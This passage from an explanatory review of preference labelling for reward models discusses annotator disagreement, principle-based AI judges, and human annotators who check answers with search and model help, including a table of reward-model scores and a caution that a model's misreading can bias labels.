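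Some of this disagreement is stable enough to learn from. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to imitate individual annotators' judgements and explanations. A separate model was then used to identify which of four annotators each imitation was based on. It did only moderately better than chance on one dataset, but the annotators' habits were easier to recognise on another. A developer could therefore record who gave each label and model the differences between annotators, as the personalised image methods do, before deciding that an unusual choice is wrong.

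Finally, somebody has to write the principles. This takes far less work than labelling, but a badly worded principle affects every judgement made with it, whereas a careless labeller spoils only a few pairs. Written criteria also leave hard decisions to the judge. For example, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o criteria for Reddit summaries that put accuracy above brevity, but told it there were no firm rules for trading one criterion off against another. People can settle some of these questions by labelling a small set of difficult examples and rewriting the principles where the judge disagrees with their labels.

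### People who check a model's reasons

A person can also use a model's help and still make the final choice. In Liu and colleagues' project, a model first described the type of task in each comparison, how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain, then wrote guidelines for judging it. Under the full procedure, annotators also had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but couldn't leave the decision to them.

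The same annotators labelled three similar sets of data with different amounts of help:

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, with the model's description | 72.1 |
| The same, with search and AI tools | 74.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets before annotation differed by up to 0.6 points, so chance could explain the gain from unaided labels but not the larger gain from the full procedure. People seem to have added most when they could check the answers, although the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of AI assistants from the benefit of an ordinary search engine. Checking also takes time, so the gain would be smaller if measured per minute rather than per label.

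Help from a model can also mislead annotators. In the search project, annotators saw the policy's analysis of what the user wanted. If the policy had misread the question, they might have judged both answers against the same misreading. A team could measure this by occasionally showing annotators a wrong analysis and counting how many accept it. If most do, their labels are largely repeating the model's judgement.
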